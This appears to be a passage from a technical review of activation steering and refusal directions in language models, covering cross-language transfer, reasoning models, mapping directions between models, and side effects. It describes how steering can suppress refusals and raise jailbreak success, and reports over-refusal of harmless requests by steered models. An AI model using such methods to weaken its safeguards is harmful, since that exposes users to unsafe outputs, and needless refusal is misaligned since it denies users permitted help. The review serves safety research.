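This raises an activation's component along the direction to $\alpha$ if it is below $\alpha$, and otherwise leaves the activation unchanged. If a harmless request starts at 1, a harmful one at 4, and $\alpha$ is 6, both end up at 6. Adding a fixed vector instead would have kept them 3 apart.

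At the highest strength Faruna tried on Qwen2.5 7B, the percentages of requests refused were:

| Language | Harmful, before steering | Harmful, after | Harmless, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Igala | 2 | 51 | 6 |
| Igbo | 22 | 60 | 10 |
| Hausa | 4 | 55 | 50 |
| Yoruba | 1 | 36 | 24 |
| Swahili | 2 | 13 | 12 |
| Arabic | 11 | 1 | 0 |

In Igala the steered model refused mostly harmful requests, but in Hausa it refused harmful and harmless ones almost equally often. Llama 3 8B did worse, refusing 96 to 100% of harmless requests in all six languages.

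Faruna's conclusion that English directions don't work in Arabic because Arabic represents safety differently is doubtful. Faruna reports that Qwen2.5 7B refused 11% of harmful Arabic requests, which is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' finding that it answered only 16%. Faruna's method of recognising refusals may therefore have missed many of the Arabic ones. Some of Faruna's figures also conflict. Llama 3 8B is reported to have refused 90% of harmful Arabic requests without steering and 21 percentage points more with it, which would total more than 100%.

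Even a correct count of harmful answers can mislead when a model understands a language poorly. Faruna read 128 of the answers and found that most apparent refusals by the smaller models only expressed uncertainty about the language, but 92% of Llama 3.1 70B's apparent refusals in Yoruba were genuine.

*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) measured this problem by asking models to summarise the goal of a harmful request in English. Four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters identified 99% of the goals for requests in English, but only 10 to 48% for requests in four languages with less training data. Among 200 harmless answers that these models gave in Chinese and Hindi, 40% were real refusals, while about half avoided the language or failed to produce a usable answer. A vector that damaged a model's ability to use Yoruba could therefore appear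 to make the model safer. Detecting this requires reading a sample of answers in each language and counting refusals separately from failures.

Misunderstanding may also help explain why some models look safer in languages they know less well. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Koyejo, 2026) tested 61 configurations of closed models in ten languages, and 22 of those configurations were more vulnerable in English than in the low-resource languages. The same data offer some support for a universal direction, since a single factor explained most of the variation in how well the models refused different kinds of harmful requests. However, this is evidence only about behaviour, and the same pattern would appear if safety training strengthened several internal mechanisms together.

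### Why safety still differs between languages

A model's safety differs between languages even though its refusal directions are roughly parallel across them. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to how well the model separates harmful from harmless requests. Outside English, the activations for the two groups lie closer together. Requests that get past the model's safety training tend to have activations between the two groups.

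Suppose a model refuses when a request passes a threshold along the refusal direction. Harmful requests lie an average of 5 units beyond harmless ones in English, but only 1 unit beyond them in another language. Positions within each group have a standard deviation of 1. A steering vector strong enough to make the model refuse 95% of harmful requests in the second language would also make it refuse about 74% of harmless ones, even though the direction is exactly right.

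Wang and colleagues measure the separation with silhouette scores. For each request, let $a$ be its average distance from requests of the same kind and $b$ its average distance from requests of the other kind. The score is

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

averaged over all requests, so it is near 1 for two tight, distant groups and near 0 for overlapping ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, it was 0.50 for English, 0.24 for Thai, 0.23 for Chinese and 0.22 for German.

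But the silhouette score for Yoruba was 0.32, higher than for German, even though the model answered 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and under 4% in German. Qwen2.5 7B showed the same reversal. At least as measured here, the explanation therefore fails for Yoruba, where it is most needed. One possible reason is that silhouette scores use distances in every direction, whereas refusal should depend mainly on positions along the refusal direction. Computing $d'$ from those positions separately for each language would test the explanation more directly.

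Ivanova's results fit the explanation better. In Qwen2.5 14B, the scores were 0.36 for English, 0.17 for Belarusian, 0.09 for Yoruba, 0.07 for Tajik and 0.05 for Bashkir. Ranking the languages by how safe the model was in each gives nearly the same order.

### Choosing the language to extract from

Wang and colleagues took their non-English directions only from languages in which the models already refused most harmful requests. Ivanova also tried directions from Bashkir and Tajik, which had little reliable influence on refusal, even in those languages. The Belarusian direction worked almost as well as the English one. Ivanova removed the directions rather than adding them, so the evidence about their use for safety is indirect.

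A likely reason is that the contrast sets contained too few refusals. If a model answers most harmful requests in Tajik, the difference in means can represent harm or wording without representing the decision to refuse. The choice of layer may matter too. At layer 30, where Ivanova extracted the directions, the Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular to the English one, but the two agreed more closely around layers 35 to 40. Comparing languages at only one layer could therefore miss a direction they share.

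For harmful actions, similar languages seem to make better sources. Bonás and colleagues studied tool calls, in which a model asks another program to do something, such as filter job applicants or change a system's settings. A model can refuse in words and still propose the harmful call. They gave models only harmful requests, sampled four responses to each, and recorded the share $z$ that contained an unsafe call. For each language, they then computed

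$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i-\bar z)\,h_i$$

where $h_i$ is the activation for request $i$, and added up the results. Requests that led to more unsafe calls than average pull the direction towards themselves, and the others push it away. If every $z_i$ were 0 or 1, the result for one language would be a scaled difference in means. Since all the requests are harmful, the contrast is mainly about what the model does.

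Subtracting the direction made Llama 3.1 8B propose fewer unsafe calls. The reduction averaged 44 percentage points when the direction came from the same language as the request and 20 points when it came from another language. It reached 48 points when the Spanish direction was used on Portuguese requests, and the directions for those two languages were very similar. Directions from other languages reduced unsafe calls on Hindi requests by only 5 points on average. *Improving Multilingual Language Models by Aligning Representations through Steering* (2025) also found that a vector transfers better between languages with similar representations.

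A direction computed from data in five languages also worked in Arabic, which was not one of the five. Unsafe calls in Llama 3.1 8B fell by 22 percentage points, though only 11 of the test scenarios had Arabic translations. The researchers checked ordinary tool use only in English, so the direction could have harmed it in the other languages.

### When the model reasons first

Reasoning models write a chain of thought, in which they work through the request, before they answer. Steering can affect both the chain of thought and the answer. The chain of thought also becomes part of the model's input, so changes to it can affect whether the model refuses.

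Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, tested how a model's written reasoning affects how easily steering can overturn its refusals. They used an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and 100 harmful requests, all of which it refused without steering. They then steered it against refusal in three conditions. In the first, the model kept the reasoning it had written without steering and rewrote only the answer. In the second, it had no reasoning, and in the third, it wrote new reasoning while steered. Steering changed the fewest decisions when the model kept its original reasoning, more when it had none, and by far the most when it wrote new reasoning.

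The original reasoning therefore seems to help the model keep refusing under steering. But the experiment never removes the reasoning without also steering the model. The model may refuse less often whenever its reasoning is missing, in which case the vector explains less of the difference. Removing the reasoning also puts a reasoning model in an unfamiliar situation.

Yang and colleagues also copied the reasoning written under steering into a run without steering, and about half of the effect remained. Zhu and Zhu's experiments left open whether the effect of brief steering lasts through the activations or through the words it produces, and this result suggests that both matter in this case.

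If a model has already reasoned its way towards answering a harmful request, adding a refusal vector only during the final answer may come too late. *Self-Guard* lowered attack success by adding its vector to reasoning models that also had safety reminders in their prompts, which is encouraging, but it didn't separate the effect on the reasoning from the effect on the answer. An experiment could separate them by adding a vector that increases refusal during only the reasoning or only the answer, and testing each on both harmful and harmless requests.

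Reasoning also affects how to select and score a direction. Arditi and colleagues chose among candidate directions by estimating the probability of refusal from the first token, but in a reasoning model this token usually begins the chain of thought. Searching for stock refusal phrases is also unreliable. On 50 answers that Yang and colleagues labelled by hand, this search detected 36% of refusals, while a Llama Guard classifier detected 84%.

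### Carrying a direction to another model

A direction from one model usually can't be added to another model's activations, because the activations differ in size. Each activation has 4,096 numbers in Llama 3.1 8B and 8,192 in Llama 3.1 70B. Even if the sizes matched, the number at a given position would mean different things in the two models.

A learned map can translate between them. A researcher runs both models on the same harmless inputs and finds a matrix $W$ and an offset $b$ such that

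$$h_{\text{target}} \approx W h_{\text{source}} + b$$

A direction is a difference between two activations, so the offset cancels:

$$\bigl(W(h+r)+b\bigr) - (Wh+b) = Wr$$

Dividing $Wr$ by its length gives the direction in the target model. For example, if $W$ turns $(x, y)$ into $(-y, 2x)$, the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ becomes $(-0.8, 1.2)$, or about $(-0.55, 0.83)$ at length 1. The original direction, copied unchanged, would have a cosine similarity of only 0.33 to the correct one.

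Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025) argued in *Activation space interventions can be transferred between large language models* that learned maps can carry safety interventions from smaller models to larger ones, according to a summary by Bonás and colleagues. Bonás and colleagues then tested whether this extends to harmful tool calls, using pairs of models from the same family. They fitted the maps only on harmless inputs and still had to choose a layer and a strength for each larger model.

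The translated direction lowered the rate of unsafe calls by 35 percentage points in Llama 3.1 70B and by 8 in Ministral 3 14B. The researchers did not steer a larger Qwen model because it had made no relevant calls on the validation requests. Scores on ordinary tool use changed by less than 3 points across all their interventions.

The result for the 70B model is less certain than it looks. The reduction in unsafe calls ranged from 12 to 39 points depending on which language model judged them. Random directions had almost no effect. But when the researchers reversed the intervention to test whether it could also increase unsafe calls, a direction computed from shuffled labels had a larger effect than the translated direction. The shuffled-label direction is a stricter control than a random one because it still lies among the directions along which real activations vary.

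Fitting the map on harmless inputs also has a drawback, because regression can learn little about a direction along which those inputs hardly vary. Bonás and colleagues also discard everything outside the 256 main components. AlphaSteer works by finding directions that are barely present in the activations for harmless requests but are present in those for harmful ones. If a safety direction lies mostly along such directions, the map will lose the most important part of it, and scaling the remainder back to length 1 will hide the loss. Measuring how much of the original direction lies within the components the map keeps would reveal the loss.

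Directions transfer more easily within a model family, because related models often share training data and methods. When Syed translated misalignment directions between families, they did no better than random or perpendicular ones.

### Checking a claim that models share a direction

Zbeeb's short research note, *Do Language Models Share Unsafe Directions in Activation Space?*, makes a broader claim about seven models from several families. Its two main measurements give conflicting results for one of the models.

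Zbeeb computed an unsafe direction for each model from 300 safe and 300 unsafe prompts, then used 3,000 harmless instructions to fit maps between models. These maps linked three small Pythia models to the largest of them, and four bigger models to Llama 3 8B. A singular value decomposition then extracted one shared direction per group, so there were two "universal" directions. On average, the models' own directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.72 with their group's shared direction.

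The figure of 0.72 should not be compared with zero, because the shared direction came from the same vectors. Even if the directions were all perpendicular, the root mean square of their cosines with the best shared direction would be 0.5 for four directions and 0.58 for three, and these are the right baselines. Mapping a direction for an unrelated topic in the same way would be a helpful control.

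Zbeeb also measured how well each direction separates safe from unsafe prompts, using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. A perfect ranking gives 1, guessing gives 0.5 and a completely reversed ranking gives 0. If two unsafe prompts score 5 and 3 and two safe ones score 4 and 1, the unsafe prompt scores higher in three of the four unsafe-safe pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

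| Model | Own direction | Shared direction |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 0.85 | 0.23 |

The shared directions did better than the models' own directions in only two of the seven models, although Zbeeb describes them as matching or beating the models' own overall. In Llama 2 13B Chat, the shared direction ranked the prompts backwards, so anyone who used it to choose the safer of two answers would usually have picked the less safe one.

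Zbeeb attributes this to differences in safety training between Llama 2 and Llama 3, and notes that it happened despite a high cosine similarity. The two findings are hard to reconcile. If $v$ is the model's difference in means and $\theta$ is its angle with the shared direction $u$, then

$$(\mu_{\text{unsafe}}-\mu_{\text{safe}})\cdot u = \lVert v\rVert\cos\theta$$

If the cosine is positive, unsafe prompts must score higher on average than safe ones, at least among the prompts used to compute the direction. This remains true after a linear map if both the direction and the activations go through it. AUROC depends on ranks rather than averages, so a very skewed distribution could make it conflict with the cosine, but it seems more likely that the test prompts were different or the map was applied inconsistently. Whatever the cause, a high cosine did not guarantee that the direction would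 work.

No single threshold worked for all the models, so each would need its own calibration. Zbeeb also tried adding the shared direction while models generated their answers, but the results were inconclusive. The note therefore offers some evidence that models share directions for detecting unsafe prompts, but no evidence that a direction from one model can make another safer.

### Small models and old ones

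Most of the models in these tests have 7 to 14 billion parameters and came out in 2023 or 2024. The main exceptions are the larger Llama 3.1 70B, also from 2024, and the newer Qwen3.5 and Ministral 3 models that Bonás and colleagues tested. Zbeeb's smallest model has 160 million parameters. The Pythia models never had safety training, so their directions can represent unsafe content but not a learned habit of refusing it. The closed models in Koyejo's study are more like the ones most people use, but only their developers can read or steer their activations.

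It is hard to predict how the results would change in larger, more recent models. Models that are better at other languages might separate harmful from harmless requests more clearly, making an English direction more useful. Longer reasoning could offset this benefit by giving the model more opportunity to return to the answer it would have given without the vector.

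## Checking for over-refusal, lost capability and weaker resistance to attack

A vector that lowers attack success can still make a model worse in ways that the test didn't measure. Before calling a steered model safer, a researcher should run four checks, each with and without the vector:

| Check | What to test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests | Everyday requests, and ones that only sound dangerous | The model refuses more of either kind |
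| General ability | Short knowledge questions, and problems that need long answers | Scores fall on either, or answers become less coherent |
| Other safety properties | Honesty, bias, sycophancy and so on | Any one of them gets worse, even if the average doesn't |
| Altered requests | Harmful requests disguised by several kinds of jailbreak, some not used in tuning | Attack success rises, even if the model still refuses plain harmful requests |

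Researchers have rarely checked whether steering weakens a model's resistance to attack. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) reviewed 12 earlier steering methods and benchmarks. Eight came with a test of fluency or general ability, and two with a test of behaviour closely related to the target, such as whether a model steered to refuse less still refuses harmful requests. None came with a test of whether that related behaviour held up under attack.

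### Small samples and short answers

If a steered model refuses none of 100 harmless requests, its true refusal rate could still be as high as 3%, so a small test can easily miss an increase in over-refusal. It helps to run the model on the same requests with and without the vector and count how many decisions change.

Ability tests with one-word answers can miss losses that appear when a model has to write longer answers. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards corrigibility, which means accepting correction from people. Its score fell by 0.8 percentage points on MMLU's multiple-choice questions, but by 6.8 on GSM8K maths problems. A test also can't detect lost ability if the model already scores zero before steering. Gemma 2 2B did so on GSM8K in Goyal and Daumé's experiments, mainly because it ignored the required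 answer format.

Steering may reduce a model's capability for reasons unrelated to safety. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that amplifying a refusal feature made Phi and Llama models more resistant to jailbreaks but lowered their general performance. Amplifying an unrelated feature, for philosophy, also lowered performance. An unrelated vector of the same strength is therefore a good control. If it does as much damage, the cause is probably the strength of the steering rather than its direction.

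### Entanglement

SteeringSafety, the benchmark that Siu and colleagues built to measure entanglement, is designed for the third check. They applied five steering methods to Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and measured the effects on 17 datasets. The largest side effects were on what they call social behaviours: sycophancy, favouring certain brands, claiming human traits and prolonging conversations. In the worst case, steering towards a different target degraded these behaviours by 76%.

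That is the extreme of several hundred results. Average entanglement for a group of properties peaked at just over 10% in Llama and about 5% in the other two models. But a modest average can hide a serious failure. If steering lowers one score by 40 points and leaves 15 others unchanged, the entanglement is only

$$\sqrt{\frac{40^2}{16}} = 10$$

Reasoning scores hardly changed, with entanglement below 2%. However, the models had to answer those multiple-choice questions in a single token, so the test couldn't detect disruption to longer reasoning, which steering sometimes causes. In tests by Goyal and Daumé, a vector trained to make compliant answers more likely cut Qwen2.5 7B's GSM8K score from 19% to 2%.

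The side effects of steering are hard to predict, even between properties that sound alike. In Qwen, steering against stereotyped answers sometimes made the model agree more often with openly toxic statements. Two vectors made for the same purpose can also have different side effects. In Llama, two methods both reduced the number of made-up facts, but one made the model more faithful to the text it was given, while the other made it less faithful.

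Siu and colleagues steered the models towards answering harmful requests, so the results for these requests need careful interpretation. The models became more sycophantic and more likely to prolong conversations. Moral judgement and explicit bias got much worse in Llama but barely changed in Qwen. With one method, Llama and Qwen became less likely to distort an opinion when asked to rephrase it. Steering towards refusal may not reverse the bad effects, because later layers are nonlinear, so someone would have to test it.

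A screen that takes little compute removes some of the worst vectors. Siu and colleagues compared the model's next-token probabilities on harmless prompts with and without each candidate vector, and discarded candidates that changed the probabilities too much. Without this screen, entanglement often more than doubled. Conditional steering also reduced entanglement but did not eliminate it.

### What plain harmful requests can hide

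Goyal and Daumé ran all the checks except the one on other safety properties, using vectors meant to reduce over-refusal. They tried five methods on four models. To protect safety, they included refusals of harmful requests among the examples that the vector should preserve. These are the results for the difference in means, before and after steering:

| Model | Suspicious but harmless requests answered | Safety on plain harmful requests | Safety on the same requests with jailbreaks |
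|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% → 92% | 97% → 93% | 55% → 27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84% → 94% | 88% → 86% | 60% → 44% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% → 100% | 95% → 87% | 92% → 77% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63% → 81% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 44% |

These vectors lowered safety under jailbreaks by 15 to 28 points, although they would probably seem successful from the first two columns of results alone. Safety under jailbreaks fell with all five methods in all four models. Vectors extracted without the protective examples gave similar results, so adding refusals to the contrast sets was not enough to preserve resistance to attack.

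Part of the difference between plain and disguised requests comes from how log-odds convert to percentages. Subtracting 1 from the log-odds of a safe answer lowers a 97% rate of safe answers to 92%, but a 55% rate to 31%. Llama 3.1 8B's results are close to both of these drops, so a uniform shift in log-odds could explain most of its change. The results for Llama 3.2 3B also fit a uniform shift. Gemma's don't, because it became safer on plain requests and less safe under attack. In general, a model that refuses nearly every plain request can lose much of its resistance to attack before its refusal rate on plain requests falls noticeably.

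Goyal and Daumé offer another explanation. In Qwen, harmful requests with jailbreaks produced activations close to those of harmless requests. A vector that makes the model answer more harmless requests is therefore likely to make it answer these harmful ones too.

### Overlap with the refusal direction

A vector doesn't have to be about refusal to change it. Let $r$ be the refusal direction, $v$ the steering vector before scaling by $\alpha$, and $\theta$ the angle between them. Steering changes an activation's position along $r$ by

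$$(h + \alpha v)\cdot r - h\cdot r = \alpha\, v\cdot r = \alpha \lVert v\rVert \cos\theta$$

If the cosine is negative and $\alpha$ is positive, every request moves away from refusal.

In the two-number example, $r \approx (0.894, -0.447)$, and the second number represented topic. Adding the vector $(0, 2)$ changes only the topic, but it moves every activation by −0.89 along $r$. Suppose the model refuses whenever the position along $r$ is above 1. The model still refuses a plain harmful request that moves from 2.24 to 1.35, but it answers a disguised one that moves from 1.5 to 0.61.

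*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) tested for this effect in six models, using vectors for behaviours such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness. Steering usually changed the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points on plain harmful requests, but often raised it by more than 30 under simple attacks. Across all the tests, the changes ranged from a 57-point rise to a 50-point fall. For one kind of attack, the cosine between the vector and the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation between vectors in five of the models, but almost none in the smallest, Qwen2.5 3B.

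As expected, the overlap also predicted over-refusal. In the Qwen models, a self-awareness vector with a negative cosine reduced refusals of harmless requests, while a vector with a positive cosine sharply increased them.

Li and colleagues also found that the same cosine had a larger effect in larger models, and concluded that those models are more sensitive. That conclusion is doubtful, because the shift depends on the vector's length as well as its angle, and the larger models' vectors may have been longer. Judging by the reported p-values, the correlations also rest on only about nine vectors per model.

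Removing the overlap helped much less than the correlation would suggest. Subtracting the refusal component from each vector shrank the average change in attack success by only 15 to 25% in the five larger models. The researchers give two possible reasons. Refusal may depend on several directions, as Wollschläger and colleagues found, and later layers may restore the removed component. The first reason could also explain the strong correlation, if vectors that oppose one refusal direction tend to oppose the others.

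A refusal vector points towards refusal by construction, so this problem is more likely to affect other safety vectors. An honesty vector with a negative component along $r$ could make a model more truthful but also easier to attack. It is useful to compute the vector's cosine with $r$ before steering, since a negative value is a warning, but a value near zero doesn't show that the vector is safe.

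### Harmless purposes and random directions

Two more studies found weaker safeguards after steering that had no harmful purpose. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) steered three models either to comply more readily or to answer in JSON. They extracted both vectors from harmless instructions.

With the compliance vector, Llama 3 8B answered 38.5% of plain harmful requests, up from 2%. This isn't very surprising, since the vector was a refusal vector with its sign reversed. The harm also came with little possible benefit, because the model had refused only 2% of harmless requests without the vector. More worryingly, the JSON vector raised attack success in Llama 2 7B from 0% to 11.5% on plain requests and from 77% to 89% under an automated attack.

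Xiong and colleagues trace much of the effect to the start of the answer, where steering changed the word probabilities most. A model that opens with a piece of JSON has already skipped the words that usually begin a refusal. They also report that steering moved about 60% of harmful requests to the harmless side of a boundary, but they drew it on a two-dimensional map that distorts distances, so the figure means little. They sensibly recommend testing the steered model again whenever the vector, the layers or the strength changes.

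Even steering in a random direction can weaken a model's safeguards. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Rogue Scalpel* that it raised harmful compliance from 0% to between 2% and 27%, depending on the model and the request. They counted incoherent answers as safe, so garbled replies didn't inflate these figures.

Overlap with the refusal direction is unlikely to be the main cause here. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{4096} \approx 0.016$ in size with any given direction, and it is negative only half the time. The vectors' size is a more likely cause, since they were nearly as long as the activations or longer. Models rescale activations before each layer uses them. Adding a perpendicular vector as long as the activation makes the result $\sqrt{2}$ times as long, so rescaling shrinks the refusal signal to 71%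 of its original size. Korznikov and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it is a reason to be wary of any very strong vector.

### Repairing a vector

Li and Kasneci argue that the part of a vector that weakens safety is largely separate from the part that produces the intended behaviour. Their method learns a direction $u$ of length 1 and removes it from the steering vector:

$$v^* = v - (u\cdot v)\,u$$

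It then scales $v^*$ back to the original length. The method is called CAST, but it is unrelated to the conditional steering method of the same name.

To find $u$, they compare the steered and unsteered models on a small set $R$ of words that are common in refusals. If $p(s)$ is the probability of word $s$ without steering and $q(s)$ its probability with the repaired vector, the safety loss on harmful prompts is the average of

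$$D_R = \sum_{s \in R} p(s)\log\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}$$

over the first four tokens of the answer. If steering lowers the probability of "cannot" from 0.6 to 0.3, that word adds 0.42 to the loss. If steering raises it to 0.9, the word subtracts 0.24. Training can therefore make the model refuse more than it did without steering.

Two constraints limit this. The repaired vector has to produce nearly the same word probabilities as the original on prompts that bring out the target behaviour, and it must not make refusal words more likely on harmless prompts than they are without steering. The full objective is

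$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{safety}} + \lambda_e(\mathcal{L}_{\text{effect}} - \varepsilon_e) + \lambda_f(\mathcal{L}_{\text{refusal}} - \varepsilon_f)$$

where $\varepsilon_e$ is a small tolerance and $\varepsilon_f = 0$. The weights $\lambda_e$ and $\lambda_f$ rise while the model violates a constraint and fall while it satisfies it, so nobody has to set them by hand for each vector, although the researchers did tune their starting values for each model.

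They tested vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness on plain harmful requests and six kinds of attack, three of which were not used in training. Each cell gives the average attack success rate, then the highest rate for any combination of vector and attack:

| Condition | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% / 43.5% | 9.0% / 20.6% | 1.5% / 4.7% |
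| Original vector | 35.0% / 63.5% | 26.8% / 59.5% | 12.5% / 51.2% |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6% / 61.4% | 18.8% / 35.9% | 10.8% / 51.4% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% / 29.5% | 7.5% / 20.3% | 2.3% / 8.3% |

Removing the learned direction worked far better than removing the usual refusal direction. The repaired vectors kept 88 to 113% of the intended effect on average, and steering with them raised over-refusal on XSTest by at most 3.2 percentage points. The constraints were necessary to keep over-refusal low. For the corrigibility vector in Llama, training without the constraint on harmless prompts raised over-refusal by 13 points, and training without either constraint raised it by 50.

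This is good evidence that the repair works, but weaker evidence that the original vector contained a separate harmful part. Removing one freely chosen direction and then rescaling can turn $v$ into any vector of the same length less than 90 degrees away. For example, removing $(0.8, -0.6)$ from $(1, 0)$ leaves $(0.36, 0.48)$, which rescales to $(0.6, 0.8)$. The second component is now large, though the original vector had none. In effect, the method trains a new vector that has to behave like the old one. That would explain why the Qwen models ended up safer than they were without steering, since removing only the harmful part of a vector should not have that effect.

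### What the repair leaves unsolved

Some weaknesses remain that the averages don't show. At one and a half times the normal strength, the repaired corrigibility vector still raised one attack's success rate against Llama by 12.5 percentage points. The repair also barely reduced the loss in maths, from 6.8 points to 6.7. The optimisation may settle on a poor solution, so each repaired vector needs the full set of checks. Li and Kasneci did not try the method on a vector meant to improve safety, such as one for honesty.

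They also did not find one direction that repairs every vector. The directions they learned for the three behaviours had cosine similarities of 0.24 to 0.84. For Qwen2.5 7B, they averaged the three directions and removed the average from a sycophancy vector that had not been used to learn them. The original sycophancy vector raised attack success by 10.6 percentage points. Removing the average direction reduced that rise to 4.7 points, while removing a direction learned for the sycophancy vector itself brought attack success 5.5 points below its level without steering.
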